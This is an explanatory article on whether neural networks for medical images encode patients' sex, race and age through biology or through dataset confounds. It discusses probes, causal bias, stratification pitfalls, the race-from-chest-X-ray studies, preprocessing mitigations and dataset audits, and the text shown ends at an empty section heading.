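# Checking whether medical image representations encode sex, race and age through biology or through dataset confounds

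## What it means for a representation to encode sex or race, and where the information can come from

Neural networks that look for disease in medical images, such as X-rays, brain scans, retinal photographs and tissue slides, turn each image into a list of numbers and compute a diagnosis from that list. The list often holds more than the diagnosis needs, and researchers have recovered patients' sex, age and race from it, in many cases from networks that nobody had trained to record them. Recovering sex and age is not very surprising, since chest X-rays show breast tissue, and bones change with age. The surprise was race, which *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) predicted from chest X-rays, a task generally thought to be beyond human experts.

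Information about sex or race in a representation may come from the patient's body, the machine that took the image, or the way patients came to be included in the dataset. The response should depend on the source. A network that recognises women by their anatomy will continue to do so at any hospital that installs it. But if it recognises a scanner used mostly for women, it has learned how one hospital schedules its patients, and a diagnosis that relies on that pattern will fail elsewhere.

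### Encoders, probes and AUROC

An encoder is the part of a neural network that turns an image into numbers. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the pixels pass through a series of layers that each apply a non-linear transformation with weights learned in training. The representation, or embedding, is the output of the second-to-last layer, commonly hundreds or thousands of numbers per image. The final layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into an output, such as the probability of pneumonia. A foundation model is a large encoder trained once on a great many images and then reused by others for many tasks.

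The numbers in a representation carry no names, so nobody can simply look up whether sex is among them. An auditor instead freezes the encoder, runs images through it and trains a small classifier on the resulting lists alone. Such a classifier is a probe, a term that *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) used for classifiers that measure a network's features without affecting its training. The commonest kind is logistic regression. For a representation with entries h₁ to h_d, the probe computes

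p(female) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b))).

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise the average of −log p over the women and −log(1 − p) over the men. This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. The probe is deliberately simple because a large classifier might work out the attribute from raw information in the list, whereas one that can only weigh and add has to rely on what the encoder has already made explicit. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026), an audit of tests for detecting faked video, restricts its probes for the same reason. A failed probe shows only that no weighted sum recovers the attribute, and a more flexible classifier might still recover it.

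The auditor then scores the probe on patients who were not used to train it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen woman gets a higher score than a randomly chosen man, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0, regardless of how many women the test set contains.

The amount of information an image contains about a patient's sex, race or age varies widely between kinds of image. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained classifiers on eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. The classifiers predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.64 from retinal photographs, and 0.98 and 0.99 from two collections of chest X-rays. For age, split at 60, the AUROC was always at least 0.80. These scores reflect what the images contain, because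 whole networks were trained to predict each attribute. A probe on an encoder trained for another task may well score lower. A high probe score also doesn't show that any diagnosis depends on the attribute, since a network can hold information without using it.

### What the labels record

An auditor can only train a probe against a label, and that label comes from records. In *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools*, Deb, Lim and colleagues (2026) use "sex" to cover sex assigned at birth, legal status, and biological characteristics such as chromosomes, hormones and anatomy. They use "gender" to cover identity, expression and the surrounding social order. Records rarely separate these. Among the studies behind a popular website of clinical calculators, Deb and colleagues found 70 that stated a sex or gender variable, of which 55 had copied it from health records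 and only 13 had asked the patients. DICOM, the international standard for medical image files, has one mandatory field for sex, "Patient Sex", with the values male, female, other and unknown. *Gender harmony* describes how this field has to serve for administrative sex, gender identity and the sex-linked characteristics used in calculations such as radiation dose.

Auditors usually narrow the sex entry further. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), a study of tissue slides, reduced it to female and male and excluded indeterminate or unknown values. The resulting label will match the anatomy of most patients but not of some transgender patients, for whom a probe that correctly detects their anatomy is marked wrong. Age is simpler, and the same study calculated it by subtracting the year of birth from the year the specimen arrived.

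Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct that arises from both how others see a person and how that person identifies, and they warn against confusing it with genetic ancestry. No organ marks a person's race, so any signal of race in the body must come from something correlated with how people describe themselves, such as ancestry, living conditions or past medical care.

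Many medical records do not even match the race that patients or their parents report. Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, asked 4,333 parents in Michigan for their child's race and compared the answers with the hospital record. Exact matches ranged from 41% to 78% across three health systems, and from 79% to 88% after the researchers merged the categories into five or six. Records were somewhat more accurate in the one small survey of adults we found. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* reports a mismatch in race for 13% of patients at an academic medical center, based on 117 completed surveys. The error rate also differed by group in a comparison cited by *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems*, where records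 correctly classified 70.9% of the people who called themselves Black and 98.8% of those who did not.

If errors in recorded race are unrelated to the image, their effect on AUROC can be calculated exactly. Let α be the share of patients recorded as Black who would not describe themselves that way, and β the share of the other patients who would. The measured AUROC is then 0.5 + (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − 0.5). In one of the Michigan systems, α was 5 out of 193 and β was 55 out of 1,192, so a true AUROC of 0.95 would fall only to about 0.92. But the errors may not be unrelated to the image. Freed and colleagues note that staff who feel uncomfortable asking may enter their own best guess, and a label based on how a patient looks to a clerk may be easier to predict from an image than one based on what the patient would say.

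### Four routes into an image

Simple causal chains help to keep the possible origins of a signal apart. An arrow means "causes".

The bodily route is the shortest: sex → anatomy → image. Breast tissue on a chest X-ray is an example.

Image acquisition can encode a patient's group when different groups go to different hospitals or wards, which use different scanners and settings. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to identify which department of Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had taken a portable chest X-ray. It was right for all 6,254 test images. The inpatient wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only when they later looked at the images. Networks pick up such traces even without being trained to. *Biased data,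 biased AI* applied an encoder trained on non-medical pictures to tissue slides from more than 140 institutions, and could identify the institution from the representation with 70% accuracy.

A third chain runs through case mix, meaning the diseases, severity of illness and ages in each group in a dataset: race → living conditions and access to care → disease → image. In CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, Glocker and colleagues report pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in 33% of the images from Black patients and 41% to 42% of those from White and Asian patients. The Black patients were also five to eight years younger on average. A network that detects effusions and estimates age therefore has some information about race, even without other cues.

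Selection has a different causal structure, in which sex and some other trait both affect who enters the dataset: sex → being in the dataset ← some other trait → image. The UK Biobank invited nine million people, and 5.5% took part. Schoeler, Speed and colleagues (2023), in *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*, found that 54.4% of participants were women, compared with 50.7% of the population the study was meant to represent. The volunteers were also healthier and better educated than the general population. Suppose that the women who volunteer are unusually fit and the men are typical. The images will then show a difference in fitness between the sexes that is a sampling artefact and does not exist in the population.

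### Why a disease model keeps the attribute

These chains explain how sex or race gets into an image. A network trained to detect disease has a reason to keep the information only if it helps to predict the training labels. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024 as *A causal perspective on dataset bias in machine learning for medical imaging*, work out when it does. They divide the image into X_Z, the visible marks of the disease, and X_A, the features that give away the patient's group. A dataset is free of bias in their sense if the label Y satisfies

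P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z).

The equation means that once the signs of the disease are known, knowing the group adds no information. It fails if any causal path connects the group to the disease, its appearance, or the label.

A *prevalence disparity* is the chain group → disease → label. In Alzheimer's disease, for example, Jones and colleagues want the network to use age, because older patients are at higher risk. They contrast this with a skin clinic that some racial groups can hardly get to. The rate of positive biopsies in its data differs by race because of who got an appointment.

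In a *presentation disparity*, group membership affects how the disease appears, which in turn affects the image. For example, breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs. But the same causal chain also applies when two regions have different referral rules for ultrasound and patients in one region arrive with more advanced disease.

In an *annotation disparity*, the group affects how the disease is labelled but not the disease itself (group → labelling policy → label). Some of these disparities are appropriate, since doctors should take age into account when they diagnose osteoporosis. Others are errors, such as when software extracts labels from radiology reports more accurately in English than in Spanish.

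Jones and colleagues point out that observational data alone cannot distinguish the two causal structures in each pair. Telling them apart requires outside knowledge. As a rule of thumb, they suggest asking whether the path would still exist in the setting where the model will be used. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) applies the scheme to sex and chest X-rays, and concludes that any of these disparities would make an ordinarily trained classifier rely on information about sex.

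Where a signal comes from and what it has to do with the disease are separate questions, so an audit that answers one has not answered the other. Breast tissue, for example, is biological but has no bearing on pneumonia. If the women in a training set have pneumonia more often than the men because of which wards supplied the images, a network can raise its pneumonia score whenever breast tissue appears. Breast tissue is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being evidence of the disease. The trace of a portable X-ray machine comes from image acquisition, yet at Mount Sinai it is a real clue to how ill someone is, because the hospital used these machines largely for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Zech and colleagues add that a model exploiting such a clue might even perform well at other hospitals and still be of limited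 use to a doctor.

### Two hospitals

An invented example shows how well a probe can predict sex from acquisition differences alone. Two hospitals contribute 1,000 patients each. Women make up 80% of the patients in hospital A and 20% in hospital B. The images reveal only which hospital's scanner took them. The best a probe for sex can do is give every image from A one score and every image from B a lower one. A random woman and a random man drawn from the pooled data form one of four kinds of pair, depending on which hospital each came from.

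| Woman from | Man from | Share of pairs | Adds to AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.64 (woman scores higher) |
| A | A | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.08 (tie) |
| B | B | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.08 (tie) |
| B | A | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0 (man scores higher) |

The pooled AUROC is 0.80. Within either hospital, every pair is tied, so the AUROC is 0.50. The pooled dataset has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, so balancing the total numbers of women and men does not prevent this confound.

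Something close to this has happened with real data. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, used The Cancer Genome Atlas, an archive of tumour slides from many hospitals. Their networks predicted the genetic ancestry of breast cancer patients with an AUROC of 0.798, which fell to 0.507 when no hospital supplied slides for both training and testing. For colorectal cancer, the same precaution lowered the AUROC only from 0.883 to 0.795, so hospital-specific signatures cannot explain all of that result. Howard and colleagues also warn that the precaution can remove a true biological association if only one hospital's patients show it.

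Pooling data from hospitals with different disease rates can inflate a diagnostic model's AUROC in the same way. Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of images were positive for pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. Sorting the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai and 0.733 on those from the NIH.

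Even within one hospital, a signal may come from the scanner. At Mount Sinai, for example, the emergency department and the wards had different machines.

### Four tests

The audits of medical images draw on four kinds of test, often several at once.

*Comparing groups* means measuring a suspected explanation, such as body size or disease, and testing how well it predicts the attribute without any image. If those predictions are barely better than chance while predictions from the images are almost perfect, the explanation cannot account for the signal by itself.

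*Stratifying* repeats the measurement among patients who share a trait. For example, *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* grouped specimens by the text of their diagnoses. *Matching* builds a test set in which the groups being compared have the same distribution of a trait. Glocker and colleagues resampled their test images to even out age and disease between racial groups.

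*Altering the image* means removing one feature, by cropping, blurring, filtering or covering part of the picture, and measuring how far the AUROC falls. A large drop suggests that the prediction depended on that feature, but a small drop may only mean that the rest of the image contains the same information.

*Testing at another site* means running the trained model on images from a hospital that supplied no training data. A signal that comes from the original hospital's equipment should disappear, but it can survive if the new site has similar machines and assigns patients to them in a similar way.

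In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) chose the proportions of sex and age in their training sets, then tested the resulting classifiers on balanced data and on two outside collections. The performance gap between the sexes mostly followed the proportions in the training set. Younger patients got better results whatever the mix, so the age gap must have another cause, perhaps in the lesions or the labels.

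### How stratifying misleads

Stratifying was decisive in the two-hospital case, but it can also remove a signal that comes from the body. Suppose A is instead people with a small frame, 80% of whom are women, and B is people with a large frame, 20% of whom are women. If the images reveal only frame size, the AUROC is again 0.80 overall and 0.50 within each stratum. But sex is one of the causes of frame size, so the signal is bodily, and holding frame size fixed removes it.

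Epidemiologists call frame a mediator in the path sex → frame → image. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, show that if the whole effect runs through the mediator, holding it fixed brings the estimate exactly to zero. If there are other paths, the estimate can shrink, grow or change sign. In their simulated example, more education raised women's risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points in total, but adjusting for smoking, which education reduces, raised the estimate to 13 points. The same problem arises when an audit holds head size fixed in brain scans. Whether to hold a variable fixed depends on the question. If women go to hospital A because it has the maternity ward, sex also affects the choice of hospital, but an auditor asking about bodies is still right to remove that path.

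Holding a common effect fixed, by contrast, creates an association between its causes that did not exist before. Suppose 20% of 1,000 women and 20% of 1,000 men have a finding that is visible on a scan. The finding cannot distinguish the sexes, so its AUROC is 0.50. A clinic then scans everyone who has the finding, plus half of the women and a tenth of the men who do not. It scans 600 women, a third of whom have the finding, and 280 men, of whom 71% have it. Among the people scanned, the finding alone now predicts male sex with an AUROC of 0.69. Being scanned is a collider, a variable that both sex and the finding affect (sex → scan ← finding). Analyzing only people who were scanned holds that variable fixed, which makes sex and the finding associated.

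An auditor can do this by accident when stratifying by diagnosis, if doctors diagnose women and men by different criteria. More often the problem arises earlier, because the dataset is itself a stratum, made up of people who were referred or who volunteered. The UK Biobank provides a test in which a biological explanation is implausible. Outside the sex chromosomes, women and men inherit the same genetic variants at the same rates, so these variants should not predict sex. In the Biobank they did, very slightly, with an estimated heritability of 2.1%. When Schoeler and colleagues reweighted the volunteers to resemble the population, the estimate fell to 1.2%, no longer distinguishable from zero, although the reweighting also cut the effective sample to roughly a third. The drop suggests selection, but *Amplification is the primary mode of gene-by-sex interaction in complex human traits* cites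 two studies that cast doubt on that explanation. Benonisdottir and Kong found no genetic influence on participation that differed between the sexes. Kasimatis and colleagues traced many of the apparent associations to a laboratory artefact, in which chemical probes for ordinary chromosomes had stuck to the sex chromosomes.

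## Race in chest X-rays

No known feature of a chest X-ray indicates race the way breast tissue indicates sex, and Gichoya and colleagues spent much of their study looking for one. They used three collections, which together held about 680,000 images of 209,000 patients: MIMIC-CXR from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and a private set from Emory University in Atlanta. Black patients made up 5% of CheXpert and 47% of the Emory set.

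The researchers trained standard image networks to classify patients as Asian, Black or White, and scored each group against the other two. They left out Hispanic patients because the collections recorded that category inconsistently. On new patients from the same collection, the networks reached AUROCs between 0.969 and 0.992. On a collection that had supplied no training images, they reached 0.955 to 0.983 for Black patients, and the lowest score for any group was 0.914, for Asian patients at Emory. Other networks distinguished Black from White patients on chest CT (AUROC 0.96, and 0.87 to 0.90 at other hospitals), neck X-rays (0.91) and mammograms (0.81).

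Jabbour and colleagues had earlier reported a much weaker result of 0.66 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.79) from 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the way that team reused a network trained on other collections lowered the score, but could not check without access to the data.

Scores this high also limit how many random errors the race labels can contain. By the formula given earlier, even a perfect network could score 0.992 for Black patients at Emory only if the two error rates, α and β, totaled at most 1.6 percentage points. In the Michigan children's records, they totaled about 7. Either Emory's records match patients' self-reported race unusually well, or some of the errors can be predicted from the image.

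### The candidate explanations

Gichoya and colleagues tried to predict race from recorded traits, without any image.

| Information given to the model | Patients | AUROC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index (BMI) | CheXpert | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Emory mammograms | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | Emory mammograms | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | MIMIC-CXR | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| Disease labels | CheXpert | 0.52 to 0.57 |
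| Age, sex, disease and body build together | Emory X-rays | 0.64 to 0.65 |

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the study, also checked whether doctors recorded BMI more often for one racial group. Predicting race only from whether a BMI was on file gave a score of 0.52.

They next tested the networks within subgroups of patients. Among patients of similar BMI, the image networks had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. Among MIMIC-CXR images labelled as having no finding, the AUROC for Black patients was 0.949, compared with 0.940 for all images, so visible disease is very unlikely to be necessary. Age and sex made no appreciable difference. The age comparison tested whether the networks were detecting the accumulated effects of hardship on the body, which should have made race easier to recognise in older patients.

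Bone density was another possible explanation, because Black patients have denser bones on average. The researchers capped all pixels at 60% of full brightness, which flattens the brightest parts of the image, and trained new networks on the result. The new networks still reached 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.945 on CheXpert.

One result in their summary table fits less well, and the main text does not discuss it. A network trained on MIMIC-CXR data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75. Balancing diseases usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may explain the drop. The drop could also mean that disease contributes more than the other tests suggest.

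### How much an elimination proves

None of these traits, as recorded, explains the signal by itself. This does not rule out differences in bodies or disease as an explanation.

Weak proxies for race can combine into a strong predictor. Suppose each proxy is normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both groups, and the group means are d standard deviations apart. Its AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If the proxies are independent within each group, their d² values add. The AUROC of 0.61 for breast density and age corresponds to d = 0.395, and the image networks' AUROC of 0.98 corresponds to d = 2.904. Matching the networks would therefore take about (2.904/0.395)² = 54 proxies with an AUROC of 0.61 each, or eight with an AUROC of 0.77 each.

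A handful of weak traits therefore shouldn't come close to 0.98, and the combined model's 0.65 is consistent with that. A few dozen weak traits might, and an X-ray contains far more measurable quantities than that. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that a combination of features could be partly responsible.

A recorded trait is also much coarser than what the image shows. BMI does not separate fat from muscle or reveal where either sits, so two patients with a BMI of 27 can look quite different on an X-ray. Body composition could therefore contribute more than a low AUROC for BMI suggests. Stratifying by BMI has the same weakness, since body composition still varies within each group. The bone test is incomplete too, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no way to check for bone left in the capped images.

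### Filters, masks and patches

Another group of experiments altered the images to find out where the signal is. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, with slow waves carrying broad shapes and fast waves carrying edges and fine texture. Banerjee and colleagues computed these waves with a Fourier transform, set to zero everything outside a central circle (leaving the slow waves) or everything inside it (leaving the fast ones), and turned the result back into an image. They then trained new networks on the filtered images.

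When the images kept only low spatial frequencies, the models still predicted race well until the circle of retained frequencies had shrunk to a diameter of about 10, which left the images badly blurred. When the images kept only high frequencies, performance stayed high even after the researchers had removed a circle of diameter 100, at which point the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray. AUROCs stayed above 0.95 at a reduced resolution of 160 × 160 pixels, and performance was still better than chance at 4 × 4.

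Noise and blur reduced performance more, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.80 for noise and 0.64 to 0.72 for blur. But in these two tests the researchers altered only the test images, so the networks had never trained on images like them. Part of the drop may come from this mismatch rather than from a loss of information about race.

The signal was also hard to trace to one part of the image. The preprint divides each MIMIC-CXR image into nine squares. With any one square blacked out, the AUROC for distinguishing White patients from the rest was still 0.90 or 0.91, so the letters and markers that technicians place in a corner cannot be the only source. Networks given only one square reached 0.87 or 0.88 with squares from the top row, about 0.81 with the middle row and 0.60 to 0.75 with the bottom row. In a separate test, images showing everything except the lungs gave better results than images showing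 only the lungs, and both did worse than the whole image.

The signal is evidently redundant, because many parts of the image contain enough of it to replace the others. This redundancy makes the signal hard to remove but does not show where it comes from, because muscle and fat lie across the whole chest, and an exposure setting or a manufacturer's contrast processing also affects every region of the image.

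### How the image was made

Gichoya and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt that the networks infer race from how hospitals take their X-rays. The results held at outside hospitals. They also held for networks trained on images from a single type of machine or a single hospital site. In MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, all patients went through the same locations and processes, "presumably independently of race".

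The last reason is the weakest. Mount Sinai showed that one hospital can use different machines for different patients, and MIMIC-CXR has a similar mix. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* reports that 60.5% of MIMIC-CXR's frontal images are portable anteroposterior views, in which the beam enters from the front. Patients who can stand usually get a posteroanterior view, in which the beam enters from the back. Testing on images from other hospitals does not rule out this kind of confound either, if American hospitals make similar choices about who gets which kind of X-ray.

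Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested how well pixel brightness alone predicts race. They used 298,827 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and three academic centres in Indianapolis, Atlanta and Minneapolis. For each image, they calculated the percentage of pixels at each grey level from 1 to 255. They gave their models only these percentages, which contain no information about where the pixels are in the image. The best model, built from decision trees, separated Black patients from all others with an AUROC of 0.77.

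That figure comes from the pooled data, and pooling probably inflated it, as in the two-hospital example. About 18% of the MIMIC-CXR images came from Black patients, compared with 40% of the images from the other centres. Predicting race only from whether an image came from MIMIC-CXR would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.63. The same type of model scored 0.60 on MIMIC-CXR alone and 0.66 on the other centres together. Across the separate datasets, the best tree models scored between 0.58 and 0.73. Grey levels therefore contain some information about race, but less than the pooled figure indicates.

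On average, images of Black patients had more pixels in a dark range that covers background, skin, muscle and some lung, and fewer in a bright range that includes bone. No grey level belongs to a single tissue, because an X-ray superimposes everything in the chest. The differences in pixel counts also don't point clearly to the X-ray machine. A larger body puts more soft tissue in the image and changes the counts, and Burns and colleagues warn that the counts still encode body build.

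To test the scanner's effect directly, the team used 72,188 Emory images from one make and model of scanner, then fixed the tube voltage and the exposure. If the networks relied on these settings, performance should have fallen. With the voltage fixed, the AUROC for Black against White patients rose from 0.65 to 0.74, and with both settings fixed it was 0.62. The results were erratic, however, and for Black patients against everyone else, fixing both settings gave 0.40, which is worse than chance. Networks given the full images were far more consistent, reaching 0.99 with or without the controls. A network can therefore recognise race without relying on differences in scanner model, voltage or exposure.

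William Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, reports that correcting for acquisition factors reduces underdiagnosis, which *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines as falsely calling a patient healthy. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite Lotter's work as evidence that technical parameters such as the view contribute heavily to race recognition.

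If a share p of one group's images and a share q of another's are anteroposterior, the view alone distinguishes the groups with an AUROC of 0.5 + |p − q|/2. A difference of 20 percentage points would give an AUROC of 0.60, and an AUROC of 0.98 would require a difference of 96 points. The view can therefore be one substantial proxy among several, but it can hardly account for the whole signal.

### Differences put into words

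Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, used a system that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. A language model proposes differences based on small samples from each set, and a second model, trained to match X-rays with text, ranks the proposals by how well they separate the full sets. To compare races, the researchers trained a classifier on 15,000 X-rays, 5,000 each from Asian, Black and White patients. It was correct about 75% of the time. They then compared the images it labelled White with those it labelled Asian, using only images labelled with more than 95% confidence.

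The sets differed mainly in devices and disease. The White set had more implanted drug ports, more breathing tubes at a particular height and more large hiatal hernias (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest). Seven of the top ten descriptions for the Asian set focused on normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs. Shen and colleagues conclude that non-biological confounders largely drive race recognition.

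The evidence supports that conclusion only weakly. The classifier may not have used a given difference between two sets of images to separate them. The system can also report only differences that its models can describe in words, and radiological language has no phrase for a slight shift in grey levels. On the team's own benchmark of 57 known differences, its first answer scored 47%. Gichoya and colleagues scored at most 0.61 when predicting race from the disease labels in MIMIC-CXR. Those labels included one for support devices, so tubes and ports, at least as coarsely labelled there, cannot explain much of a signal that reaches 0.98.

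### Processing the image to weaken the signal

Even if the image features that carry information about race cannot be found, it may be possible to prevent a diagnostic network from encoding that information. Sutariya and Petersen tested three ways of preparing X-rays before training. Masking blacks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. Cropping cuts the image to a rectangle that contains both lungs. Contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE) evens out the contrast within small tiles of the image, with a cap to limit how much it amplifies noise.

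They trained disease detectors on 34,400 frontal images from MIMIC-CXR, one per patient. Then they froze each encoder, trained a new final layer to predict race, and tested disease detection and race prediction on MIMIC-CXR and on 51,627 images from CheXpert. The table gives average AUROCs over five training runs.

| Preparation | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Race, CheXpert | Disease, MIMIC-CXR | Disease, CheXpert |
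|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which lowered the race score on CheXpert with almost no harm to diagnosis. Masking lowered the score further but harmed diagnosis at the outside hospital.

There is limited evidence that cropping helps. It did not lower the race score on MIMIC-CXR. On CheXpert, the score came from a race layer trained on Boston patients, so a lower score may mean either that the representation holds less information about race or that it encodes the same information differently in Stanford images, in a form the Boston layer does not detect. Training a new race layer on CheXpert representations would distinguish between these explanations. Cropping also had mixed effects on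 fairness. The average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups shrank from 0.078 to 0.068 on CheXpert but grew slightly, from 0.033 to 0.035, on MIMIC-CXR.

Sutariya and Petersen's score before any special preparation, 0.64, is more striking than the changes that followed. Banerjee and colleagues got 0.80 to 0.86 in a similar earlier experiment with a disease detector trained on MIMIC-CXR. Sutariya and Petersen had already removed side views, kept one image per patient, balanced diseases across groups in the test set, and randomly rotated and flipped images during training. *Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) links that last step, known as augmentation, to weaker detection of race. Any of these choices could have lowered the score, as could the inclusion of Hispanic patients as a fourth group, and the experiment was not designed to separate their effects.

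### Auditing the dataset before training

Most of these studies start with a suspected feature and test it. G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), instead screens every attribute that a dataset records. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues developed it from an earlier version for images (*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, 2025). Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues had tested that version by planting nearly invisible artefacts in datasets (*Data AUDIT*, 2023).

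Each attribute gets two scores. *Utility* measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis. For an attribute A and a label Y it is the mutual information

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. The researchers adjust the result for chance, so that 0 means no information and 1 means that the attribute settles the label. *Detectability* measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. The researchers train a network to predict A on part of the data, apply it to the rest, and compute the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it scores high on both.

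If a disease changes how the image looks, a network in the detectability test might predict the attribute by recognising the disease. To prevent this, the audit trains a separate network for each value of the disease label. If the label instead depends on the image, it may be a collider, and holding it fixed would then create a false association, so the audit does not split the data by label.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign. The year of the photograph had a utility of 0.052 and a detectability of 0.86, and the height and width of the original image scored about the same. Age had a utility of 0.035 but a detectability of only 0.11. Skin colour was fairly detectable, at 0.42, but had no utility.

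Image height can reveal which camera or clinic an image came from. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic that use different cameras, where a network can learn to associate one camera with cancer. To estimate how much such associations could reduce performance, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark with a chosen utility to the lesion images, then reversed its relation to the diagnosis in the test set. When the mark's utility matched those found for the real attributes, the AUROC fell by about 0.2 in this worst case.

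An attribute that scores high on both measures may be a real cause of the disease rather than a shortcut, and someone who knows the field has to decide which it is. A low score for race can be just as misleading. In an audit of medical notes for stigmatising language, clinical specialty had more utility than race or sex in two of three tasks. But about 95% of the paediatric patients in those records were Black, so a model that encodes specialty also encodes much about race.

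Drenkow and colleagues did not audit chest X-rays, but their method could be adapted by putting race in place of the diagnosis and scoring the view, the scanner and every other recorded setting. This would show which settings are both informative about race and visible in the image, but it would miss unrecorded factors, such as how a technician positioned the patient or how the manufacturer's software processed the image. Most records also omit the distribution of fat, muscle and bone. Burns and colleagues suggest CT, where software can outline each tissue and measure it separately. Banerjee and colleagues propose using ultrasound and magnetic resonance imaging, which do not use X-rays, to isolate any biological mechanism.

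## Race in heart ultrasound and heart MRI

Studies of heart ultrasound and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) have reported very different accuracy in predicting race. Networks trained on ultrasound videos from a Los Angeles hospital recognised race only slightly better than chance, while networks trained on MRI scans of British volunteers were right 96% of the time.

### Sex, age and race in ultrasound videos

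An echocardiogram is an ultrasound video of the beating heart. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), Duffy, Clarke and colleagues collected 433,469 of these videos from 30,762 patients at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, and one video from each of 99,909 patients at Stanford. They removed everything outside the fan-shaped ultrasound picture, shrank the videos to 112 × 112 pixels and gave their networks 16 frames from each.

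Duffy and colleagues trained their main networks on Stanford videos of the four-chamber view of the heart. They tested these networks on new Stanford patients and on Cedars-Sinai patients, and trained a separate set on Cedars-Sinai videos of the same view. The table gives AUROCs for sex and race, and the average error for age.

| Attribute | Trained and tested at Stanford | Trained at Stanford, tested at Cedars-Sinai | Trained and tested at Cedars-Sinai |
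|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Black against the rest | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Asian against the rest | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| White against the rest | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Age | 7.4 years | 9.3 years | 9.7 years |

For comparison, guessing the average age for every Cedars-Sinai patient would give an error of about 13 years, if their ages are roughly normally distributed.

Duffy and colleagues conclude that what the networks learned about sex and age carries over to other hospitals, but what they learned about race does not. The race scores are far below the 0.97 to 0.99 that networks reached on chest X-rays. But when the Stanford networks were tested at Cedars-Sinai, the AUROC fell by 0.08 for sex and by only 0.03 for identifying Black patients. The Stanford networks also recognised race at Cedars-Sinai better than the networks trained there, which is hard to explain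 if they had learned something peculiar to Stanford's patients. One possible reason is that Stanford supplied more than three times as many different patients for this view, so the Cedars-Sinai networks may have scored low partly because their training data had too little variety.

### Changing the mix of patients

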